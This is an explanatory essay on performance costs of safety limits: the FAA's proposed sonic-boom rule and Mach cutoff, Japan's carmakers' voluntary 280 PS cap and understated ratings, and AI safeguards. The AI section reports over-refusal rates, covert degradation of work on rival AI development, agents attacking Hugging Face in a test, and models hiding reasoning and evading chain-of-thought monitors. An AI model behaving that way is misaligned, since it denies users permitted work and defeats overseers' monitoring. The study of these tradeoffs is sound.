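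The operator would first have to show the FAA, through measurements or an approved model, that its flights met the limit, and explain how they would keep meeting it. The FAA would then issue a finding, with conditions, that covered the operator's flights generally, so the operator would not need permission for each route. Planes with louder booms could still get special authorisations for tests.

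The FAA took its 0.11 psf limit from two studies. In one, NASA flew a plane just slowly enough that its boom did not reach the ground and measured the pressure that remained. In the other, from 1980, government researchers in New England recorded faint booms from Concorde flights after the sound had bent back down from the upper atmosphere. The FAA found that at 0.11 psf or less, only a low rumble and inaudible booms remained. It did not have the data to work out how much boom people would tolerate, so the limit reflects what one flying technique can achieve.

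The agency's economic analysis counts $2.4 million of savings on paperwork over five years, but gives no figure for the value of faster travel or the cost of keeping booms off the ground. Many estimates of performance loss have the same gap.

### Flying just above the speed of sound

The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in warm air, and air near the ground is usually warmer than air at cruising altitude. As a shock wave descends, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends upward.

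In still air, a shock wave moves forward at the same speed $V$ as the plane that makes it. Where the local speed of sound is $a$, the wave's path makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal, and

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a}{V}$$

As the wave descends into warmer air, $a$ rises and the path flattens. If $a$ reaches $V$ before the wave reaches the ground, the path becomes level and the wave turns back up. The plane can therefore fly as fast as sound travels near the ground without its boom landing there. Sound travels at about 760 mph in air at 15°C and about 660 mph at −56°C, a typical temperature at cruising altitude, so the highest possible speed is

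$$M = \frac{760}{660} \approx 1.15$$

When the ground is at −10°C, the limit falls to about Mach 1.10. A tailwind at cruising altitude also carries the plane and its shock wave forward faster, so the pilot has to fly more slowly through the air. High ground leaves the wave less room to turn. The operator therefore needs good weather data for the whole route and software that adjusts the plane's speed as conditions change. Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff with a test aircraft in February 2025.

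The table shows how long a 2,500-mile cruise would take at different speeds, leaving out wind, climb and descent.

| Speed | Time | Could it meet the 0.11 psf limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85, an ordinary airliner | 4 h 27 min | yes, it makes no boom |
| Mach 1.1 | 3 h 27 min | yes, at Mach cutoff in suitable weather |
| Mach 1.4 | 2 h 42 min | only if the plane's shape makes its boom very weak |
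| Mach 2, like Concorde | 1 h 54 min | not with a boom like Concorde's |

Mach cutoff would restore only part of the lost performance. It would save passengers an hour, about two-fifths of what they would save at Concorde's speed.

### What the X-59 is for

A plane that flies faster than the cutoff needs a quieter boom. NASA's X-59, an experimental jet that Lockheed Martin built, has a very long nose and other features that should keep its shock waves from merging, so people on the ground hear a thump instead of a crack. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). By late October it had reached Mach 1.53 and flown at its intended Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026).

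Those flights showed that the plane works, but NASA still has to measure how quiet it is, using instruments in the air and on the ground. The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* reports a thump of 75 decibels as already achieved, but that is a design target. NASA then plans to fly over selected communities, ask residents what they thought of the sound, and give the answers to American and foreign regulators. Those answers could give the FAA evidence of how much boom people will accept, which it lacked in 1973 and still lacks.

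The proposed rule might not allow even a successful X-59. The FAA says it would keep forbidding quiet booms above 0.11 psf until there is more research, and it expects the first operators to rely on Mach cutoff.

### Objections and the state of the rule

Acousticians object that peak pressure is a poor measure of annoyance. It leaves out how quickly the pressure rises, how long the sound lasts and which frequencies it contains, as *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) explains. Experts convened by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 2014 considered about 70 measures and set overpressure aside early. Many acousticians prefer perceived level, which weights a sound roughly as the human ear does.

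Two sounds with almost the same peak pressure can disturb people to very different degrees. Popular Science puts the pulse of bass near the speakers at a concert at about 6.5 pascals. The FAA's limit is about 5.3 pascals, but NASA described the rumble that remains at Mach cutoff as similar to background street noise. De Vries adds that manufacturers might design planes to the pressure limit and then face a different measure a few years later.

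The FAA leaves out "focus booms", the louder booms that planes make when they accelerate or turn sharply, because they are brief, they affect small areas, and pilots can limit them. That is probably reasonable for occasional flights, but someone who lives where every plane on a busy route accelerates might disagree.

Earthjustice and the Sierra Club want to keep the ban. They argue that booms would disturb people and wildlife for tens of miles on either side of a flight path, and that faster travel for the wealthy doesn't justify the extra pollution. Meeting the noise limit would weaken the first argument but not the second. Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed to lift the ban before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new aircraft.

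The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports repeal but wants a more flexible standard than a fixed figure. CEI (2026) also warns against requiring permission for each flight, which the FAA does not intend to do.

The comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and as of 27 August the FAA had not issued a final rule. It planned a second proposal for later in the year, according to its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). The agency has until June 2027 to finish its permanent noise standards, which must cover take-off and landing as well as sonic booms. It does not expect anyone to apply to certify a new aircraft under the first rule alone.

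Congress may act separately. The House passed Nehls's bill in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. According to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026), the House bill would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight without special authorisation as long as no boom reaches the ground. A law would be harder for a later administration to reverse than an FAA rule.

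### Capping performance and capping harm

A cap on performance gives manufacturers no financial reason to reduce the harm that performance causes. Suppose airlines would pay $30 million more for a plane that could fly supersonic over land. Under the 1973 rule, a firm that cut its plane's boom from 2 psf to 0.1 psf would earn none of that money, because the plane would still have to slow down at the coast. Under the proposed limit, it could earn all of it. The car emissions standards of the 1970s worked like the proposed limit, since they restricted pollution and left engineers free to recover the lost power.

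A cap on harm rewards only the improvement that gets a product under the limit. In the same example, a firm that cut its boom to 0.2 psf would earn nothing, and a firm already at 0.1 psf would gain nothing by reaching 0.05. A cap also rewards only what the regulator measures, so a designer who made a boom's pressure rise more gently, which would bother people less, would get no credit if the peak pressure stayed the same. Finally, a cap covers only the harm the regulator chose. The speed ban also prevented the extra fuel burn that worries Earthjustice, but a limit on boom pressure does not control it.

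Two facts weaken the case that the form of the 1973 rule, a cap on speed, held back quiet supersonic flight. Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff four months before the President ordered the repeal, so at least one firm thought the work worth pursuing while the cap was in force. The FAA had also said from the start that quiet flight might one day be possible, which gave firms some hope that it would change the rule for a quiet plane. Still, the first special authorisation on the FAA's list came 30 years after the ban and went to a spacecraft.

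The FAA may also have had no usable alternative in 1973. Anyone with radar can check a plane's speed, but checking its boom takes microphones along the route or a model that regulators trust. Without an acceptable boom level to enforce, a limit on booms might have led to either no protection or years of argument over each flight. Even with such a level, airlines in the 1970s may not have had the forecasts and computers to fly at Mach cutoff reliably. The better criticism is that the FAA kept the speed cap long after researchers had learned to predict and measure booms.

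The next few years may provide a clearer test. If the FAA adopts the boom limit and workable airport noise standards, and manufacturers still sell no supersonic airliners for overland routes, then cost was probably the main obstacle. If they do sell them, it will still be hard to tell how much sooner they would have done so under a boom limit instead of a ban.

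## The Japanese carmakers' voluntary limit on engine power

From 1989 to 2004, Japanese carmakers advertised almost no car for their home market with more than 280 metric horsepower (PS), which equals 276 horsepower. They also limited their cars to 180 km/h (112 mph). No law required either limit. Some of the cars produced much more power than advertised.

The power limit was an informal understanding, and most accounts of it come from car magazines and enthusiast websites. The speed limit is better documented, because the industry's delegate confirmed it to a government committee in 2008.

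### Street gangs and rising road deaths

The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, which draws on The Japan Times, traces the idea to the mid-1970s, when gangs called *bosozoku* rode and drove through Japanese towns ignoring traffic rules. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) suggested that makers limit all new vehicles to 180 km/h. The public liked the proposal, and the makers adopted it. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* instead dates the speed limiter to 1989, the same year as the power limit.

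From late 1974 the government also required new cars to carry a chime that rang when an ordinary car went above 105 km/h, just over the highest legal speed in Japan, 100 km/h. It dropped the requirement in 1986. According to the minutes of a Cabinet Office committee on speeding, *最高速度違反による交通事故対策検討会 第１回 議事録（案）* (2008), a transport ministry official explained that European rules did not require such a device, so foreign critics called the chime a trade barrier. He thought the ministry had also considered how much the chime helped, since drivers determined to speed could ignore it.

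A voluntary limit avoided that dispute because it applied only to firms that accepted it. This also meant that sellers of imported cars could still advertise any engine power they liked.

Japan's annual road deaths passed 10,000 in 1988. According to The News Wheel, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association believed that high speeds caused deaths and asked carmakers to limit engines to around 280 horsepower. The request came as Nissan launched a new Fairlady Z with exactly 280 horsepower. If the Fairlady was among the most powerful cars on sale, the limit took little or no power from existing models. Buyers instead missed out on later increases, much as American buyers gave up some acceleration when fuel-economy standards tightened.

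Car and Driver gave a different motive in a 2004 article quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*. It said the makers mainly wanted to avoid a horsepower war in a country with a top speed limit of 62 mph. The makers could have had both motives, since a horsepower war would have been expensive for them, and embarrassing while road deaths were rising.

Fear of regulation may also have encouraged the carmakers to limit engine power. The transport ministry's *Aiming to Form a Safe and Pleasant Automobile Community* (1992) describes a crisis that some called the second traffic war, in which speeding caused many crashes. In March 1992 an official council recommended stronger safety standards for vehicles. But there is no clear evidence that the government ever threatened to limit engine power by law.

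### More power than the brochure said

The agreement applied to advertised horsepower, so makers could comply by understating an engine's power. Mitsubishi appears to have done this with the twin-turbo GTO, which it rated at 276 horsepower in Japan. It sold the car in the United States as the 3000GT VR-4 and rated it at 320. According to Car Throttle, the two had no mechanical differences.

Car Throttle calls it a "dead giveaway" that both versions had the same torque, 308 lb ft. Power depends on torque and engine speed together:

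$$\text{horsepower} = \frac{\text{torque in lb ft} \times \text{rpm}}{5252}$$

If the engine makes its maximum power at 6,000 rpm, it needs 242 lb ft of torque at that speed to produce 276 horsepower, and 280 lb ft to produce 320. Both are below 308 lb ft, and a turbocharged engine usually reaches its highest torque at lower speeds. An engine with 308 lb ft could therefore truthfully have either power rating, depending on how well air flowed through it at high revs, so the identical torque proves little by itself. Mitsubishi's two ratings for what was reportedly the same engine are stronger evidence, though different test procedures might explain part of the gap, as they did when American makers moved from gross to net ratings.

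The best-known example is the Nissan Skyline GT-R, which Nissan also rated at 276 horsepower. Estimates of its real power vary:

| Car | Advertised in Japan | Other figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi GTO | 276 hp | 320 hp | Mitsubishi's American rating |
| Skyline GT-R, R32 generation | 276 hp | about 300 hp | Car Throttle's estimate |
| Skyline GT-R, R34 generation | 276 hp | 330–340 hp | dynamometer tests |
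| Skyline GT-R, R34 generation | 276 hp | over 350 hp | Car Throttle's estimate |

The dynamometer figure comes from *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?*, an article on the enthusiast website Garage Dreams. The article describes what testing generally finds, so it is weaker evidence than one documented test of a car in factory condition. Owners often modify turbocharged engines, so a used GT-R may make more power than it did when new.

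The usual test of a finished car adds another uncertainty because it uses rollers to measure power at the wheels. The gearbox, axles and tyres absorb some of the engine's power, and the tester has to assume how much. If a car delivers 280 horsepower at the wheels, an assumed loss of 15 percent implies 329 at the engine, and an assumed loss of 20 percent implies 350. The GT-R probably exceeded its rating, but these sources don't establish whether it was by 10 percent or 25.

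Some cars exceeded the limit openly. Car Throttle says the agreement exempted the makers' in-house tuning firms. Nissan's tuning firm sold the 400R, a reworked Skyline with 395 horsepower, and Subaru's sold a limited-edition Impreza with 296.

### Why nobody objected to the false ratings

Buyers may complain or sue if a maker overstates a car's power, but they have little reason to if it understates it, because they get more than they paid for. Rivals might have objected, but several of them seem to have been understating power too, and the government had no power limit to enforce.

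Like the Japanese limit, General Motors' internal limit on advertised horsepower applied to a number that the maker chose and no outsider checked. Pontiac met the limit by understating the power of the Firebird's engine.

The agreement may still have held back real power somewhat. A maker that spent money on a stronger engine could not advertise the extra power, so it gained less from the work. Enthusiasts could learn the truth from magazines and each other, but most buyers would have seen only the official figure. This is an argument from incentives, and nobody knows how powerful the cars would have been without the agreement.

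Understated ratings also make the later growth in power look larger than it was. Nissan's 2007 GT-R had 473 horsepower, 71 percent more than the advertised figure for the R34. If the R34 made 335 horsepower, the increase was about 41 percent.

### The end of the agreement in 2004

The News Wheel reports that JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, told the press in July 2004 that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the agreement. Members of ClubLexus (2004), a forum for Lexus owners, were lamenting the news by early August.

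If Koeda said this about speed, he was almost certainly wrong. The 2008 committee considered OECD material citing a rule of thumb that cutting average speed by 5 percent cuts road deaths by 20 percent. He may have meant engine power, which would be easier to defend. Either way, JAMA's members wanted to sell more powerful cars, so the association's claim is weak evidence without the supporting analysis.

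On 7 October 2004, Honda launched a new version of its Legend saloon with a 300 PS (296 horsepower) engine. Honda (2004) advertised the power alongside all-wheel drive and a night-vision system that could detect pedestrians and warn the driver. A luxury car with safety equipment was probably easier to defend than an equally powerful sports car would have been. In November, Honda announced that the Legend had won Japan's Car of the Year award.

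Car and Driver wrote that Honda had broken the agreement. But if Koeda had already called in July for the agreement to end, Honda was only the first carmaker to take advantage. Honda must also have started designing the engine well before July, so it either expected the limit to end or was prepared to report less power than the engine produced.

Other carmakers soon followed. Mitsubishi rated its next Lancer Evolution at 284 horsepower, and Car Throttle puts a hybrid Lexus SUV at about the same power. Makers whose engines already exceeded 276 horsepower could respond just by publishing a more accurate figure. A maker that broke the agreement would have gained only a short lead before its rivals matched it, which may help explain why the agreement lasted 15 years. Car and Driver wrote that people in the industry had long expected the others to follow once one maker went first.

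Foreign competition also helped end the agreement. By the early 2000s, according to Car Throttle, European and American firms were advertising much more power for cars that competed with the best Japanese models. The agreement did not bind these firms, so buyers could choose their cars instead. The News Wheel also says the limit hurt Japanese makers abroad, but this is doubtful. The agreement covered cars for the Japanese market, and it did not stop Mitsubishi from advertising 320 horsepower in the United States. The pressure to end it more likely came from imports sold in Japan and from the awkwardness of publishing a figure that enthusiasts knew was false.

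### The speed limiter that stayed

Japanese carmakers kept the 180 km/h speed limit after they dropped the limit on power. At the 2008 committee meeting, their delegate, who worked for Nissan, confirmed that it was still their voluntary standard. He said the carmakers had discussed changing it but could not agree on another speed because they had no technical basis for choosing one.

Cheating on a speed limiter is harder to hide than giving a false power rating, since anyone with a test track can check whether a car stops accelerating at 180 km/h. The limiter also makes little difference to owners, because it takes effect 80 km/h above the highest legal speed, whereas drivers can use extra power at legal speeds when they overtake or join a motorway.

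Some cars allowed higher speeds where this did no harm to other road users. The delegate described a system that let the driver switch off the speed limiter with a button, but only when satellite positioning showed that the car was at a racetrack. The limiter came on again when the car left.

The committee asked whether the limit should be lower. Japan already required heavy trucks to have speed limiters set at 90 km/h, only 10 km/h above their speed limit, and members of parliament had asked why the margin for cars was so much larger. The delegate answered that few crashes happened above 100 km/h and that a limit just above that speed might stop drivers from escaping danger. He also said that cars had to be able to reach 100 km/h uphill, but a limiter does not prevent that. A crash researcher on the committee suggested that a limit of 130 or 140 km/h could make cars cheaper, because makers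 would not have to design them for faster crashes. The delegate agreed that this was possible.

Importers were more worried about a legal requirement. Their delegate asked the committee to be very cautious about making any new equipment compulsory, because of the effect on his members.

Motorcycle makers later reached an agreement on speed that, unlike the Japanese car agreement, included the main foreign competitors. Suzuki's 1999 Hayabusa could exceed 300 km/h, and makers feared that European governments would restrict or ban such machines. From late 2000, Japanese and European firms informally limited their motorcycles to about 300 km/h. This required only a small reduction in performance, with the Hayabusa's top speed falling from between 303 and 312 km/h to 299.

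### No evidence of fewer deaths

No study appears to have tested whether the power limit reduced road deaths, and the timing gives little sign that it did. The ministry was still describing a traffic crisis in 1992, three years after the limit began. Deaths fell later in the decade, as airbags, better seat belts and antilock brakes spread. They kept falling after 2004, and the total for 2008 had just reached 5,000 by 23 December, about half the level of 1988. The official who opened the committee's meeting credited seat belt use and action against drink-driving, among other measures.

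A limit on top speed could have prevented few of the roughly 5,200 fatal crashes covered by police figures presented to the committee. The driver mainly responsible was exceeding the speed limit in 38 percent of them, but only 75 crashes, or 1.4 percent, involved speeds above 100 km/h. One official pointed out that even a limiter set at 100 km/h on every vehicle would have addressed only those 75. A limiter at 180 km/h could have affected only a fraction of them, although the figures do not count crashes that the existing limiters had already prevented.

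The committee reached a similar conclusion in a later report, the Cabinet Office's *最高速度違反による交通事故対策の現状と今後の動向等*. In the chapter on countermeasures, it judged that extending speed limiters beyond heavy trucks would have little effect on crashes overall, because many life-threatening crashes happened at 100 km/h or less. About nine in ten people the committee surveyed nevertheless thought cars needed a limiter or a speed warning on at least some roads. The committee suggested developing devices that drivers could choose to fit, and saw more promise in systems that adjust to the local speed limit.

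Limiting power could in principle do more than limiting top speed, because extra power makes it easier to speed on any road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, told The Autopian that its past research had found more powerful vehicles were more likely to exceed the speed limit. But the Japanese agreement affected only the most powerful cars. The committee's chairman noted that Japan's small *kei* cars, which were becoming much more common, could barely reach 120 km/h.

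In 2008, four years after the agreement ended, a delegate from the Japan Automobile Federation, a motorists' club, estimated that only about 10 percent of cars in Japan had stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Autopian's argument that dropping the limit made sense once the system became common therefore does not fit Japan well, though powerful cars may have been more likely to have it.

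A better test would compare death rates in the most powerful models with those in ordinary cars before and after 2004. Researchers would first need to know how much power each model really had, which they can't learn from the makers' published ratings.

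## AI safeguards that reduce what a model can do

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but has filters that block advanced work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but looser filters, and only vetted organisations can use it. The two versions differ in what users can do with them, whereas Mitsubishi reportedly sold one engine under two power ratings that made little difference to the car. Comparing the two Claude models gives an unusually direct measure of how much capability the stricter filters remove.

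Governments imposed most of the performance losses in the older cases, but AI developers have mostly chosen theirs, under safety policies they wrote.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models, describes how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes requests that look related to hacking to a separate AI model, called a classifier, which either blocks them or lets them through. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

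Anthropic charged the same price for the versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it released in June. The filters therefore imposed a nonpecuniary cost on Fable's users, who got a less capable product.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 science and engineering tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Given the margin of error on the 5.1-point gap, the true penalty could be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. The June versions scored 45 and 42 percent.

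The performance loss was much larger in cybersecurity. The filters activated throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, so the company treats Fable 5.1 as no better than Opus 4.8 at those tasks. In one test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131.

This loss is mostly intended, because the ability to attack computers is itself the hazard. But attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, so the filters also stop some legitimate work. Anthropic tries to tell the two apart by the kind of code each tends to work with. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be studying. The filter also blocks some people with innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

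OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version does defensive work such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. Fortune (2026) reported that approved customers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use Astra for common defensive tasks.

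By November Anthropic had released another pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The table shows who could do what at each release.

| Release | What most users get | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 answers requests about cybersecurity and most about biology and chemistry | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure firms, with some biology researchers to follow |
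| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The model may search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs | Vetted organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Defensive security work, with exploit creation blocked | A small group of testers, then approved defenders |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 answers high-risk security requests and Opus 5 answers most biology research requests | Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks |

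Published scores can hide the performance penalty from safeguards. OpenAI notes that its results on one test of exploit writing reflect the access that approved defenders get, not the version most customers use. Such scores resemble gross horsepower ratings, while Anthropic's two Terminal-Bench scores are closer to a gross and a net rating for the same engine.

### Skill lost in safety training

Filters sit outside the model, but training can change what the model itself can do. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers usually train such models in several stages, including one that improves their reasoning and another that teaches them to refuse dangerous requests.

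*Safety Tax* (2025) tested the effect of safety training given after reasoning training. Reasoning training had made the models less safe. Safety training reversed this but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two sets of safety training examples compared, DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did but also reduced their accuracy more.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this loss precisely. If $J(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the tax is

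$$T = \max\{0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\}$$

The tax is 6 for a model whose score falls from 70 to 64, and zero for one whose score rises to 71. This definition leaves out forgone gains. If the developer could have used the same training time to raise the score to 75, the model that reached 71 is 4 points worse than it might have been. Car buyers forgo performance gains in the same way under fuel-economy standards.

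Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable sacrifice and concludes that methods available by then had reduced it to a slight loss. It cites earlier work in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models was the most effective remedy.

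Later methods try to change the model less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work that froze the parts of a model most important for reasoning during safety training. It also describes a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better tradeoff between safety and reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples instead of copying them from a larger model, as earlier methods did, and its experiments on two families of open models showed favourable tradeoffs. These results suggest that much of the tax is incidental. But researchers usually choose the tests for their own methods, and these studies used open models, which may not behave like the largest commercial ones.

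Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. This compares two generations, not Astra with and without safety training, so a general improvement in ability could have hidden any performance lost to that training.

Developers have also begun to deliberately limit what their models can do. According to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, Anthropic acknowledges that it used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development. The company says ordinary programming is unaffected. To check that claim, outsiders would need a version of the model without these limits. Mythos 5.2 may not be one, because it has the same weights as Fable.

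### Harmless requests refused

A filter that catches dangerous requests will also catch some harmless ones, and the rate depends on who is asking. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested filters trained on examples written from a list of allowed and forbidden content. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A research chemist might be wrongly blocked every day by a filter that an ordinary user would rarely notice. Larger filters made fewer mistakes, which suggests that the errors came from too little knowledge of chemistry.

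*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences.

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5, and the difference could be chance. But Opus 4.8 refused only about a sixth as many harmless sequences. At least for this task, then, a model can refuse much less harmless work while refusing about as much dangerous work.

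The model's own refusals add little to the filters' mistakes. Without the filters, Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless questions on sensitive subjects and answered 94.7 percent of the harmful ones safely. On Anthropic's consumer website, where the model also receives written safety instructions, it refused 0.34 percent of the harmless questions and answered 99.5 percent of the harmful ones safely. The gain in safety seems worth the extra refusals, although Anthropic wrote both sets of questions.

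For long tasks the share of requests that a filter blocks is a misleading measure. If a filter fires on each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that it interrupts a task of $n$ steps at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 250 steps is 71 percent. Similarly, when Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to rebuild whole programs, the filters sent at least one step to an older model, Opus 5, in 72 percent of attempts, although they rerouted under 1 percent of all steps. Most attempts would have failed if the filters had stopped the task instead, but rerouting only made the work slightly worse on a few steps.

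Filters also use computing power. Anthropic's first version needed 23.7 percent more computation, according to figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models. With that increase, the same machines can serve about 19 percent fewer requests. That version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later reported that its filters used roughly 1 percent of computation on one model and refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries on another. The before and after figures come from different models and measures, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

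The computing needed to run safety filters is a compliance equipment cost, because the developer can pay for more computers and leave the user's product unchanged. But a slow filter makes the user wait while it checks a request, so OpenAI has used small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower one should examine, and sometimes runs the slow check while the model is already answering.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

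Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and developers use other AI models to check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Developers might get better results from training methods that make the steps unreadable to people, such as rewarding a model for compressing them into shorthand. Keeping the steps readable means giving up whatever performance such methods would add.

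Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has quantified that sacrifice. To do so, they would have to train the same model both ways and compare the results, much as Anthropic did with filters for Fable and Mythos. They have reported that the readability of their models' reasoning is declining. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

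OpenAI calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research but released Astra with less readable reasoning. The company did not say that it had traded readability for performance, but it accepted the loss in a model it wanted to sell, relying partly on its finding that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol.

Monitoring the reasoning has its own price. OpenAI checks all of Astra's work that involves tools, at what it calls significant compute cost.

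### Withholding tools and autonomy

Some safeguards restrict what a model may do without changing what it knows. OpenAI's monitor on Astra can pause a task when the model appears to be acting outside its authority. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's servers stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The design resembles a derate on a diesel truck, which can also be triggered by a false alarm.

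In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went much further and proposed building advanced AI that does not act at all. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would give uncertainty estimates. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world, so it would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. They also suggested using it as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's planned action would cause harm, and people could block any action above a set risk.

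The obvious drawback of limiting a model to answering questions is that customers increasingly pay for systems that act. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to convert a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. A question-answering system could explain how to do the conversion, but the team would still have to do it. Anthropic also says that Fable's lead over the company's other models grows with task length, so limiting a system to answering questions would rule out the kind of work in which new models have improved most.

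No one has built a Scientist AI of comparable ability, so the size of the penalty is unknown. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with and without tools give a rough idea of how uneven the penalty might be.

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reading specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Writing code for a mechanical part from images (1.0 is a perfect match) | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 60.9% | 65.0% |

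Tools doubled the model's scores on tasks where it could run code, inspect an image and check its work, but added little on tasks that mostly required knowledge. This suggests that a Scientist AI would lose less performance in answering scientific questions than in engineering. The comparison is imperfect because such a system might safely use a calculator or crop an image.

A programmer can turn a system that only answers questions back into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. The proposal's safety would therefore depend partly on who controls access to the system, as it does for Mythos.

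### Releasing later

A developer can also delay a release until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic gave its first model of the Mythos class to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026 and said it would release similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 about nine weeks later. Safety may not explain the whole delay, because the April model cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, so perhaps few ordinary customers would have paid for it.

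Delaying a model's release and filtering its use are partly substitutes. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. If it had waited until the filters were more precise, users would have had fewer harmless requests blocked, but they would not have had the model in the meantime.

OpenAI delayed both training and release. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for future versions until it had set stricter requirements. It restarted the main run on 28 August. It had also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay keeps the whole model from every customer, including the large majority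 who would never have triggered a filter, but it is temporary and does not reduce what the model can do once released.

### What customers and rivals did

Most customers seem to have had little reason to complain. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered its filters. The people who did trigger them were often the specialists with the most use for an advanced model, so the complaints came from a small, vocal group.

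The sharpest dispute was over a limit that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Users might get worse work without knowing why. Anthropic withdrew the measure within about two days and promised to tell users whenever it blocked or diverted a request, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic called the secrecy a mistake. The measure also protected Anthropic's business, since it was meant to stop competitors from using Fable to build rival systems.

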